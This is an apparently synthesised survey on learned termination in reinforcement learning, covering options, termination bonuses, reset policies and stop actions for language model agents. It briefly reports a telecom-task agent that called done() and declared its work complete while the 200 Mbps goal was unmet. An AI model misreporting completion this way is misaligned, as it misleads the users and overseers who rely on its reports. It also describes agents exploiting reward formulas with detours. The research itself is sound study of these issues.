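# Learned termination actions and deliberation costs in reinforcement learning

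## Agents, rewards and two meanings of stopping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most work in the field concerns what to do next. A smaller body of work, going back to the 1990s, concerns when to stop. It covers when an agent should drop one behaviour for another, how large a penalty each switch should carry, and what happens when one of the agent's actions ends the whole attempt. This work has a new use in language model agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task by writing messages and calling software tools. Some of the tasks people give these agents are infeasible, so that no permitted sequence of actions can complete them, and a developer may want the agent to notice this and give up. One approach is to give the agent a stop action that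 ends the attempt, and to reward the agent for using it. The older research applies only in part to this approach, because it mostly concerns switching from one behaviour to another.

### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a number, the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Many tasks come in episodes, separate attempts that each finish in a terminal state, after which the environment resets and a fresh attempt begins. The agent's aim is to make its return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

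G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, and at γ = 1, delay has no effect on its value.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives a small example, a grid of four rooms joined by single-cell hallways. The agent moves one cell at a time. One hallway is the goal, where any action pays +1 and ends the episode. All other steps pay 0. In the original, one move in three goes in an unintended direction, but suppose here that every move works. An agent that starts seven moves from the goal and takes the shortest path then has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48. This is the value of its starting state, meaning the expected return from there under a given policy. The value of an action is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. In the cell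 next to the goal, stepping into the hallway is worth 0.9. Stepping the other way leaves the agent two moves from the goal and is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, so the wrong step has an advantage of 0.73 − 0.90 = −0.17 and the right one has an advantage of zero. Many training methods work by making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

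### Options and call-and-return execution

People make decisions at different time scales. Someone travelling to a distant city decides whether to fly or drive, then how to reach the airport, and much later which digit to dial for a taxi. Sutton and colleagues introduced the option, a behaviour that lasts several steps, so that agents could do the same. An option has three parts. Its initiation set lists the states in which it may start, its policy selects actions while it runs, and its termination function, written β, gives the probability that it ends in each state. For example, an option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door, have a policy that reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and end once the door is open.

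An option can end for reasons other than success. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, Sutton and colleagues suggested setting β to 1 when the robot has docked and also wherever the charger is out of sight, because the docking policy is not useful there. The termination function does not record which of these happened. It also depends only on the current state, so an option that should time out after fifty steps, for example, needs a more general rule that takes into account everything since the option began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fixed rules, thresholds, learned durations and triggering events alongside the usual smooth probability. An ordinary action can be treated as an option that always ends after one step.

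A higher-level policy, the policy over options, chooses among the options available in the current state. The standard arrangement is call-and-return execution. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes it as a loop in which the agent picks an option, follows that option's policy until β ends it, and picks again. The loop runs until the episode is over (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017, *When Waiting is not an Option*). The agent therefore makes decisions at two levels, and β determines when it samples a new option (*OneDemo*, 2026).

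Abel (2020) traces one such run through the four rooms in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, at cell (1,1), and picks an option that takes it to the hallway at (6,3) in seven moves. Each time the agent enters a new cell, the option ends with probability β. Inside the room β is 0, so the option continues after each of the first six moves. In the hallway β is 1, so the option ends and the agent chooses again.

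Ending an option early can be worth a good deal. Put the goal at (6,3), and suppose the agent stands in the middle of the room at (3,3) while running an option that leads to the other hallway, at (3,6). If it carries on, it walks three cells up and then six back to the goal, for a return of 0.9⁹, or 0.39. If it ends the option at once and picks the one that leads to the goal, it needs three moves and gets 0.73. The value of continuing the current option minus the value of choosing again is the option advantage, here −0.34. Bacon and colleagues write the value of arriving in a state with an option still running as

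(1 − β) × (value of continuing) + β × (value of choosing again),

so a higher β helps exactly where the option advantage is negative, and the termination gradient, the update that trains β, uses that fact. The gain in the example comes entirely from the second choice. Had there been no second choice, ending the option at (3,3) would have left the agent in the middle of the room with nothing.

### The same terms for a language model agent

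This vocabulary applies to language model agents with little change. The state is the task description, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools act on, such as files or a customer database. The actions are messages and tool calls, the policy is the language model, and an episode is one attempt at one task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes the usual set-up as a loop in which a runtime, the software around the model, supplies context and the model acts through tools until someone decides that the task is done.

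Reward typically arrives only at the end, from an automatic checker. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming tasks, each task is to write a patch that fixes a real issue from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the patch succeeds only if it passes the official tests. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who use the collection in *LAGO*, note that it gives no partial credit. In training with such a checker, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats writing an answer to a mathematics problem in the same way, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, no discount, and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The value of a state is then the probability p that the attempt will end in success.

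### Ending a behaviour and ending the task

Wu and colleagues carry options over to language models almost literally. A meta-agent splits a task into parts and hands each to a specialised sub-agent, which they define as an option consisting of a language model with tools, a role description, a verifier and a termination condition. The condition fires when the sub-task is completed or verified, when it fails, or when the sub-agent reaches its execution limit. The result then goes back to the meta-agent, which acts again, so a sub-agent that gives up ends a behaviour but not the task. The meta-agent may reuse another sub-agent from its library or, when earlier ones keep failing in the same way, create a new one.

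Stopping can also mean ending the task. Many agent frameworks let a signal from the model decide whether the loop continues. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated telecom task in which the agent, a GPT model, had to achieve a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, then called a function named done(), which declared the work complete. The runtime stopped with the goal unmet, and there was no higher level to notice this and send the agent back. The function done() is meant for announcing success and a stop action for giving up, but after either one the agent takes no further action, and the reward the checker gives at that moment is the last of the episode.

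In the options framework, the end of an episode also ends whatever option is running, because Sutton and colleagues set β to 1 in the terminal state for every option, but an option can end without ending the episode. A designer can therefore learn rather little from a good β for a behaviour about when to abandon a task. A good β depends on whether continuing the option is better than choosing again. When stopping ends the task, the agent cannot choose again, so the comparison is between continuing and the reward for stopping.

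### Why success-only reward gives no reason to stop

Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the agent also has a stop action with reward 0. If the agent continues, it succeeds with probability p, so its expected reward is p. Continuing is therefore better than stopping whenever p is above zero, even at p = 0.02, where the agent fails 49 times out of 50. Discounting does not change this, because it shrinks the reward for a late success but cannot make it negative. When p is zero, the two choices have the same expected reward, so even on an infeasible task the agent loses nothing by working until its budget runs out.

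*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves the same point for single questions. If a grader gives 1 or 0, and "I don't know" always gets 0, then abstaining is never the best response. The proof assumes that for every grader the model might face, some answer other than an abstention scores 1. With finitely many possible answers, at least one must then have a positive chance of scoring, and giving that answer beats abstaining. The assumption fails for infeasible tasks, because nothing the agent does on them can score. An agent that knew it was facing such a task would be indifferent between stopping and continuing. But an agent that sees even a one per cent chance that the task can be done still has a higher expected score if it continues.

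Chen and Li (2026) show in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that training on this reward can push a model away from stopping when it solves mathematics problems under a hard limit on length. Each attempt ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The training method samples a group of attempts at the same problem and sets the advantage of each to its reward minus the group average. If only right answers earn a reward, the expected advantage of giving no answer is −p(G − 1)/G, where G is the size of the group and p is the chance of a right answer. For eight attempts and p = 0.25, that is −0.22. A wrong answer has the same expected advantage, so the method discourages giving no answer as much as giving a wrong one.

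If no attempt in the group succeeds, all rewards and therefore all advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens every time on an infeasible task. Training therefore never teaches the model to stop on the tasks where stopping would be right, while the feasible tasks keep making stopping less likely. Because one network handles both kinds of task, it probably becomes less likely to stop on infeasible tasks too.

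Chen and Li also follow the process over time in a simplified model with two quantities, the probability a that the model attempts an answer and the probability q that an attempt succeeds. With success-only reward, a grows at the rate a(1 − a)q, so it rises towards 1 as long as q is positive. This is desirable for a solvable problem, since a model that does not try cannot improve. Chen and Li therefore argue for using success-only reward during training and leaving the decision to withhold an answer to a separate step afterwards. The result does not cover infeasible tasks, where q is 0 and the equation predicts no change in a.

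Real training rewards often have more terms than a simple 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the extra terms do not necessarily help an agent learn when to stop. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains a tool-using agent with a reward that falls by 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth, down to a floor of 0.3. This reduction applies only to completed tasks, so a failed attempt of a hundred steps loses nothing for its length. Failed attempts also receive partial credit for each required action they get right, so the agent can gain by continuing even when it cannot finish. There is a good reason for the partial credit, since without it 38% of the training tasks gave every attempt the same reward and hence no signal. But the reward has "no positive term for correct abstention", and the paper therefore does not present abstention as learned from reward.

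To make stopping the better choice, a designer has to change one side of the comparison. If the work still ahead costs c on average, whether or not it succeeds, and a stop pays b, then stopping is better when

p − c < b.

The condition never holds when c and b are both zero. A penalty for each step raises c, and a termination bonus, a reward for choosing to terminate, raises b. With c = 0.03 and b = 0.10, the agent should stop once its chance of success drops below 13%. Davidov and colleagues derive the version without a step penalty, in which the best policy abstains exactly when the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining, and they require that reward to be greater than zero. Even a small bonus matters on infeasible tasks, where the agent is otherwise indifferent between stopping and running out of budget. Chen and Li write that "rewarding explicit refusal alone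 would break that tie". Choosing the size of b is harder, because the agent can also collect the bonus on tasks it could have finished.

Stopping early benefits the people who run the agent, since it frees time and computing power for other work. However, the agent's return covers a single episode and ends at the terminal state, so it does not include this benefit unless the designer adds it, either as a penalty for continuing or as part of the reward for stopping.

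## Deciding what happens after the agent stops

A developer who gives an agent a stop action has to decide what happens after the agent uses it. Control can pass to another behaviour, or to a routine or person that repairs the situation, or the attempt can end. Researchers have built systems of each kind. The choice largely determines what the agent loses by stopping, and therefore when stopping is worthwhile.

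### A termination action with its own bonus

In the standard options framework, an option ends with a probability β that depends on the state. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard Combining Skills in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the ending into an action. They add a termination action, written τ, to the actions an option can choose from, and choosing it ends the option at once. Each option has its own reward signal, separate from the reward for the task, and this signal includes a payment for choosing τ, the termination bonus. The option ends when

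termination bonus > best value of continuing.

The value of continuing is the discounted sum of the option's own rewards from this point on, including any bonus it can collect by ending later. The rule is deterministic, so it can only represent options whose β is always 0 or 1. Barreto and colleagues prove that it can represent all such options.

In the simplest case, the bonus is a fixed number z wherever the option ends. Suppose an option passes through three states. The agent receives a reward of 0.8 for leaving the first state and 0.3 for leaving the second, and no further reward is available in the third. The discount factor is 0.9.

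- With z = 2, continuing from the second state is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, so the option carries on and ends in the third.
- With z = 4, continuing from the second state is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9, so the option ends there.
- With z = 10, continuing from the first state is worth only 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, so the option ends before it has done anything.

The bonus has to be large compared with the rewards because continuing the option only delays the bonus by a step, which reduces its value by a tenth of z. Without discounting, the delay would not reduce its value at all, and no bonus would be large enough to end the option while there was still reward to earn. With a stop action that ends a task, the agent normally forgoes the bonus if it succeeds, because success ends the attempt too. But if delay carries no penalty and the agent can stop at any moment, it still has no reason to stop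 early rather than late.

The rule also depends on the agent's skill, because the value of continuing is what this agent can earn, not what a perfect one could. The ending point therefore moves during training. Barreto and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an agent that cannot yet earn more than the bonus should perhaps end the option. The same property is riskier in a stop action for whole tasks, where a weak agent would give up on feasible tasks and miss the practice it needs to improve.

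In the Option Keyboard, control passes after τ to a higher-level "player". The player blends a few basic behaviours by weighting their reward signals, runs the blend until τ, and then chooses new weights. It receives only the task reward earned while the blend runs. The termination bonus affects when each option ends but adds nothing to the player's return, so the player cannot gain from ending options for their own sake. A bonus for ending the whole task, by contrast, is part of the return that training maximises.

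Barreto and colleagues tested the system on a foraging game, in which the agent keeps two nutrients within bounds by picking up food, and on a simulated four-legged robot that runs to moving targets. Blending behaviours clearly helped in both. However, the researchers set by hand when each behaviour should end. Once the agent had eaten, or the robot had run for eight steps, every action except τ incurred a penalty of 1. The experiments are therefore good evidence for blending but provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn good timing from a bonus.

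Later work on the keyboard has not filled this gap. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) describes a version in which the higher level may choose new weights at every time step, so no termination decision is needed. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) ends each option after a fixed five steps. Lengthening the options from five steps to fifteen raised the score on one running task with a simulated cheetah from 5,256 to 5,967, but lowered it on another from 3,249 to 2,888. The best length evidently depends on the task, but the paper leaves learned termination to future work.

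### Handing over to a reset policy

A robot that learns by trial and error needs someone to put things back after each attempt. If it knocks an object off the table, learning halts until a person picks the object up. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, reduced this work by training two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting state.

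The algorithm can also use the reset policy to block the forward policy's actions. Before the agent takes an action, the algorithm checks the action's value under the reset policy. If the value is below a threshold, Q_min, the algorithm cancels the action and switches to the reset policy, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. In the simplest case, where the reset policy's reward is 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that a reset will succeed. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action after which the agent has less than a 40% chance of getting back. A person steps in to do a hard reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

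In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a task where a simulated robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with standard training and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it no longer spent its training time at the bottom of the cliff.

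Two settings control the trade-off between caution and progress. The first is the threshold. Raising it to 80, out of a maximum of 100, gave nearly the same reward on the puck task with 33% fewer hard resets. The second is the number of failed resets allowed before a person steps in. With one attempt allowed, the agent needed 64% fewer hard resets on the puck task than with standard training. Allowing four attempts cut the number by another factor of 2.5 but reduced the reward by up to a quarter, because a stuck agent learns nothing while it keeps trying.

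The method relies on value estimates for situations the agent has hardly seen, and these can be badly wrong. With a single network estimating the values, the puck agent failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore used twenty networks in most experiments. In the grid world, the agent explored well only if all the networks had to agree before an abort. If the average estimate or any single network could trigger an abort, a high threshold kept the agent from ever solving the task. The robot tasks showed little difference between these rules. No version could avoid a new kind of danger, because the reset policy learns that a state is a trap only after the agent has been caught in that state or a similar one.

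An early abort is based on whether the agent can return to its starting state, not whether it can finish the task. In one grid world, two goals gave the same reward, but the agent could not leave one of them. The reset policy stopped the agent from entering that goal, even though doing so would have completed the task. A language model agent with the same rule might refuse to send an email a user had requested, because sending it can't be undone. It might also spend hours rereading the same files on an infeasible task, because reading is reversible.

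### Calling a person

Waiting for several failed resets is a slow way to discover that the agent needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained the agent to recognise irreversible states and to request a person when it classified its current state as irreversible. The person resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has passed through as reversible or not. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the algorithm can find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 14 labels for a run of 10,000 steps.

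On simulated object-handling tasks, the agent asked for help about 100 times in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times less often than earlier methods required. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction relative to one of those methods, Leave No Trace, to the agent asking when it predicts that a state is irreversible instead of waiting to see whether a reset works. The request is a kind of stop action that the agent chooses, but the person responds by letting the agent continue training from a fresh start.

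### Stop and Wait in a computer-use agent

*Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system in which stopping does end the attempt. The system is a small agent for desktop tasks such as copying text and managing files. One network picks the kind of action, such as a mouse movement or a keyboard shortcut, and another fills in the details. The kinds include four higher-level actions: Start, Stop, Wait and Text_Input. Wait gives a page time to load, and Stop is for when the task is complete.

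Training compares each action with a script of the correct sequence. Choosing Stop before the end of the script incurs a penalty of 2.0, because the designers meant it to signal success and wanted to discourage the agent from using it to give up. The agent may still have learned to give up, since after more than three steps without progress it receives a penalty of at least 2.0 on every further step, and would soon lose less by stopping than by staying stuck. Dong and colleagues do not report whether this happened. All 135 tasks were feasible, because the team replayed each script and corrected those that failed.

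It is unclear how much Stop and Wait contributed, because no experiment removes Stop or Wait alone. The best two-level agent earned 89.5% of the maximum reward and a version with one flat list of actions earned 59.5%, but the two agents differ in their whole structure. Dong and colleagues also report 92.1% success on simple tasks, but their detailed results give that figure as a share of the maximum reward. For hard tasks, they report 58.8% in one place and 72.2% in another.

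Another problem with treating this as evidence about stopping is that the agent received placeholder images instead of real screenshots. It also received the task's identity and the number of steps taken so far, so it could memorise where Stop belongs in each script. Recognising from the screen that a task is finished is harder, and recognising that it cannot be finished is harder still.

### Why zero is not a neutral value for an ending

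When nothing follows a stop, the time after it adds zero to the agent's return by convention. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is zero at every step. Barreto and colleagues also use an absorbing state for an option that has ended.

If stopping is worth zero, whether the agent should stop depends on the value of continuing. An agent might have ten steps of work left, with no discounting and no reward for finishing. If the reward is −1 per step, continuing is worth −10 and the agent does best to end the episode at once. Changing the reward to +1 per step makes continuing worth 10, so the agent does best to put off the end as long as it can.

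*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to reverse its behaviour, because the ended future keeps its value of zero while the value of every other future falls. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally does not change an agent's choices, since every possible future loses equally. A designer can avoid the problem by setting the reward for the ended state explicitly.

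Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. The methods they studied train a network to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and reward the agent for actions that look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward can never be negative. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The first move earns about 0.3, the second about 0.48, and a move back from the second state to the first earns roughly nothing. At a discount of 0.99 the expert's route has a return of

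0.3 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77.

An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before it finishes gets

0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.48 ≈ 1.06.

The detour pays better than the behaviour it is supposed to imitate, because reaching the goal cuts off the flow of rewards.

An agent trained with this formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. The same bias helped on a simulated one-legged hopper, where staying upright is most of the task. When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the network so that every action earned the same positive reward, the hopper agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. Good results on the hopper are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert. Another formula can give positive or negative rewards. Its rewards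 tend to be negative early in training, and agents often learned to end the episode quickly to avoid them.

They fixed this by having the network also learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that an ending counts as good if the expert's demonstrations end the same way. A reward of r at every step after the end adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return. At a discount of 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step is worth 0.99 at the moment of stopping, so rewarding the absorbing state is equivalent to giving a one-time termination bonus of that size. Xie and colleagues use the same idea as a penalty. They treat an irreversible state as if it gave slightly less than the lowest possible reward at every step forever, which makes being stuck worse than any amount of unsuccessful work.

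A penalty per step can make quitting worthwhile for a language model agent even when stopping earns no reward. If the agent has a 20% chance of earning a reward of 1 and needs thirty more steps at a penalty of 0.01 each, the expected return from continuing is −0.10, compared with 0 for stopping. A designer who adds the penalty only to keep attempts short therefore also changes when the agent abandons them.

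### Running out of time

An episode can also end because the clock runs out, and it is easy to give this kind of ending the wrong value. Many learning methods update the value of a state towards a target. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- at a true ending, the target is the last reward, r
- otherwise, the target is r + γ × (the estimated value of the next state).

A limit that exists only to keep training episodes short belongs in the second case, because the task itself would have continued. Common training software treated it as the first, so agents learned to expect no further reward after an arbitrary cutoff. With this corrected, the simulated hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit on other simulated walkers, especially those that often reach the time limit.

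If the time limit also applies when the agent is in use, it is a true ending, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show why with a small grid that has two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, staying put has none, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that didn't know the time left always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of arriving. An agent that did know went to a goal if there was time and otherwise stayed where it was. The penalty for moving was enough to teach it to give up on goals it couldn't reach in time, without a stop action or a bonus.

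A stop action that ends the task is always a true ending, so its target is only the stop reward. If the software mistakenly adds the estimated value of a next state, the agent receives credit for work it will never do. Methods that score whole attempts, which are common in language model training, avoid this error because they don't estimate the value of a next state. The agent still needs to see its remaining budget under these methods, since a 20-step plan that may be sensible with 50 steps left is hopeless with 10.

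### Comparing the destinations

The table sets out how the destination changes the decision. A false abort means stopping an attempt that would have succeeded.

| After the stop | Value of stopping | Cost of a false abort | On an infeasible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another behaviour | Value of the best next choice | Usually small, since the agent can often resume | No gain from switching |
| A recovery routine or a person | Value of a fresh start, minus the cost of recovery | The recovery and the lost progress | No gain, unless the person changes the task |
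| Nothing | The stop reward | The whole value of the success | The stop reward |

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the agent has a 20% chance of success if it continues. If another behaviour would succeed half the time, switching to it is worth 0.5, so the agent needs no bonus for stopping. If a person can restore a situation from which the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the designer subtracts 0.1 for the interruption, calling that person is also worth 0.5. If nothing follows the stop, the agent should continue unless the reward for stopping exceeds 0.2. On an infeasible task, switching is worth 0, calling the person is worth −0.1, and stopping with nothing to follow is worth whatever reward the designer has chosen for it.

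Switching and recovery have value only if the task is feasible. In the robot studies, Eysenbach and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can return to the start from at least one of the most rewarding states, and Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the best policy never leaves the region from which the agent can return. Under those assumptions, another attempt always has some value. Without them, an agent could keep aborting and resetting indefinitely, so it would need a separate way to end the task.

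How the agent learns when to stop also depends on what happens next. If another behaviour follows, the rewards it earns show whether switching was a good idea, and the termination gradient can use them. If nothing follows, the agent never sees what would have happened had it continued. Its only feedback on the decision is the stop reward, whose accuracy depends on how well the designer judged what stopping is worth.

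When a language model agent stops, it usually hands the task back to a user, which looks like calling a person. The effect on training depends on whether the user's next actions count towards the agent's return. If the user supplies a missing password and the same episode continues, the agent can learn that asking was useful. If the episode ends with the agent's last message, the password comes too late to affect the return, and the agent learns only from the stop reward.

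## Learning when to end a behaviour from reward alone

An agent can learn when to end a behaviour, or option, from the task reward alone, without a bonus for ending or a penalty for switching, because it keeps earning reward after it switches. A rule for when to end an option has existed since the 1990s, and a method for learning this gradually has existed since 2016. The mathematics is sound, but the learned options tend to end after every step, and recent experiments suggest that learning when to end them adds little to performance.

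### The interruption rule

Suppose an agent already has a set of options and knows their values. Let Q be the value of continuing the current option from a given state, and V the value of choosing again there. V is the average value of the available options, weighted by how often the policy over options would pick each one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed comparing the two at every step and ending the option whenever

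Q < V.

They proved that an agent using this interruption rule does at least as well from every state as one that lets its options finish, and strictly better from any state where an interruption might follow.

The proof changes the agent's behaviour one option at a time. At first, the agent may interrupt only its current option, and all later options finish as before. Interrupting replaces a future worth Q with one worth V, which is higher, and changes nothing before that moment, so the expected return rises. The same argument applies to the next option and to every one after it. The agent does not have to interrupt everywhere the rule allows, so it needs reliable values only in the states where it interrupts.

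Interrupting options can improve performance a lot with little extra computation. In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each heading straight for a landmark. If the agent reaches each landmark before turning towards the next, the journey takes 600 steps. With interruption, it turns earlier and takes 474 steps, while the best possible path takes 425. In another example, each of two options brings a sliding mass to rest at a different point. Reaching the second point takes 121 steps with interruption and over 200 without it, because without interruption the mass has to stop at the first point on the way.

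In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated aircraft that observes a set of sites through changing cloud and must return before its fuel runs out. Planning each small movement would have involved about 24 billion combinations of state and action. With one option for flying to each site, there were 874,800, few enough to calculate the values exactly. Interrupting the options earned significantly more reward than completing each flight, presumably because the aircraft could turn away when the weather changed.

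An agent could even choose an option again at every step and never commit to one. Options would still be useful because planning with them can make the values much quicker to calculate. But the theorem assumes exact values for a fixed policy over options, and while an agent is still learning, its values are inexact and its policy changes.

### From the rule to a gradient

Option-critic, introduced by Bacon and colleagues, learns the policy inside each option, the termination functions and the values that guide the choice of option, all from the task reward. The designer only has to set the number of options. Because β is the probability that an option ends, training can adjust it in small steps, so the interruption rule determines whether to raise or lower β instead of serving as a yes-or-no test.

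The derivation starts from the value on arrival given earlier, which in these symbols is

U = (1 − β)Q + βV.

Let A be the option advantage, Q − V. Harb and colleagues rearrange the equation as

U = Q − βA.

With Q and V held fixed, a small increase in β changes U by −A times that increase, so it helps only where A is negative. In practice β is the output of a function with adjustable parameters, ϑ, so the effect of changing ϑ is

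−(∂β/∂ϑ) × A.

This covers only the current state. Q and V also depend on ϑ, because they include the value of arriving in later states, where the option may end too. Differentiating them produces the same expression for the next state, multiplied by the discount, then for the state after that, and so on. Adding these terms together gives the termination gradient:

gradient of the expected return = −Σ w × (∂β/∂ϑ) × A.

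The sum runs over all pairs of a state and an option, and w is the discounted frequency with which the agent arrives in that state with that option running. The agent does not need to calculate the sum, since it meets the pairs roughly in proportion to w as it acts. After each step it applies the update

ϑ ← ϑ − α × (∂β/∂ϑ) × A,

where α is the learning rate.

In the earlier example of an agent running an option that leads to the wrong hallway, A is 0.39 − 0.73 = −0.34. Suppose that each state has its own parameter and that β = 1/(1 + e^−ϑ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At ϑ = 0, β is 0.5 and the slope ∂β/∂ϑ is β(1 − β) = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.25, ϑ rises by

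0.25 × 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.021,

which moves β from 0.500 to 0.505. If A stays the same, about 160 such updates bring β to 0.9.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered from the change faster than two agents without options. With four or eight options, the options were also more likely to end near doorways, although nothing in the set-up marked the doorways. This suggested that an agent could learn sensible places to switch options from reward alone.

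### Why options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that the termination gradient tends to shorten options over time, which can end in option collapse, where options last a single step. This happens because V is the value of the best option in a state if the agent always picks the best option when it chooses again. The current option cannot be worth more than that, so A is either negative or zero. β rises when A is negative and stays the same when A is zero, so it never falls.

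In the example, the option leading to the wrong hallway has an advantage of −0.34, so its β rises. The option leading to the goal has an advantage of 0.73 − 0.73 = 0, so its β does not change. However, the estimated values keep changing during training. If another option temporarily has the highest estimated value in that state, β also rises for the option leading to the goal, and it does not fall when the goal option has the highest value again.

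Errors in the estimates have the same effect. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse partly to these errors, which can make another option look better than the current one when it isn't. Suppose two options are both worth 0.50, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. One time in four, the current option's estimate is too low and the other's is too high, so A appears to be −0.10. The rest of the time, A appears to be zero. The average is −0.025, so β rises even though the options are equally good. With eight equal options, the estimate for at least one of the others is nearly always too high, and the average is about −0.05.

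Random exploration offsets this only slightly. If the agent picks between the two hallway options at random one time in ten, V falls to 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.713. The better option now has an advantage of +0.017, so its β can fall, but the worse option's advantage of −0.323 pushes its β up about nineteen times as strongly.

In Atari games, Harb and colleagues found that the average termination probability rose to 100% very quickly unless they added a deliberation cost, a penalty for each ending. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026), Ammoura, Kayal and Daher measured a milder collapse in the four rooms. After 5,000 training episodes, the standard method's options lasted 1.46 steps on average. A typical episode of 26.6 steps contained 17.1 endings, and only 7.4 of them led to a different option. After the others, the agent immediately picked the same option again. The survey *Discovering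 Temporal Structure* (2025) describes a second failure, in which a single option runs throughout every episode, and lists more general solutions as an open area of research.

The collapse can happen even when the gradient is correct. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues proved in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) that raising β never lowers the value of the final solution, given a fixed set of options and an agent that always picks the best one. The agent loses nothing by ending an option, because it can pick the same one again, and it gains whenever a better one is available.

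An agent generally learns faster with longer options, but the termination gradient does not account for this, because a policy's expected return does not depend on how quickly the agent learned it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to combine faster learning with the benefit of shorter options. They let options run for a long time but calculated values as if the options ended more often. In a pinball game, assuming a moderate chance of ending worked best over all of training, while assuming an end at every step gave slightly better results at the end.

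### Comparing learned endings with an end at every step

If ending at every step does no harm, an agent that always does so should perform as well as one with a learned β. Liu and Jing (2026) tested this mathematically and by experiment in *When Do Options Help?*. They wanted to explain why option-critic agents reach the goal faster when they have more options. The improvement could come from behaviours that last several steps, as researchers had often concluded, or from having more separate policies to choose from. As a control, Liu and Jing set β to 1 everywhere, so that each option lasts one step before the agent picks a new one.

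The termination gradient moves β towards a rule under which an option continues only if its estimated value is strictly higher than that of choosing again. The outcome depends on whether the agent uses the same estimates to choose options and to end them.

If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimate, the rule is identical to ending at every step. V is then the highest of the estimates, so the current option's estimate cannot exceed it and the option always ends. The agent therefore takes the same actions as the control. This proof assumes that an option ends when its estimate equals V, whereas the gradient leaves β unchanged in that case. The difference has no effect on this agent, because it would pick the same option again.

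When the agent explores, the rule for ending an option and the rule for choosing the next one can use different value estimates. One standard exploration method adds a bonus to the estimated value of options the agent has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total. If the termination rule uses the estimates without the bonus, it can keep the agent in its current option even when another has a higher total.

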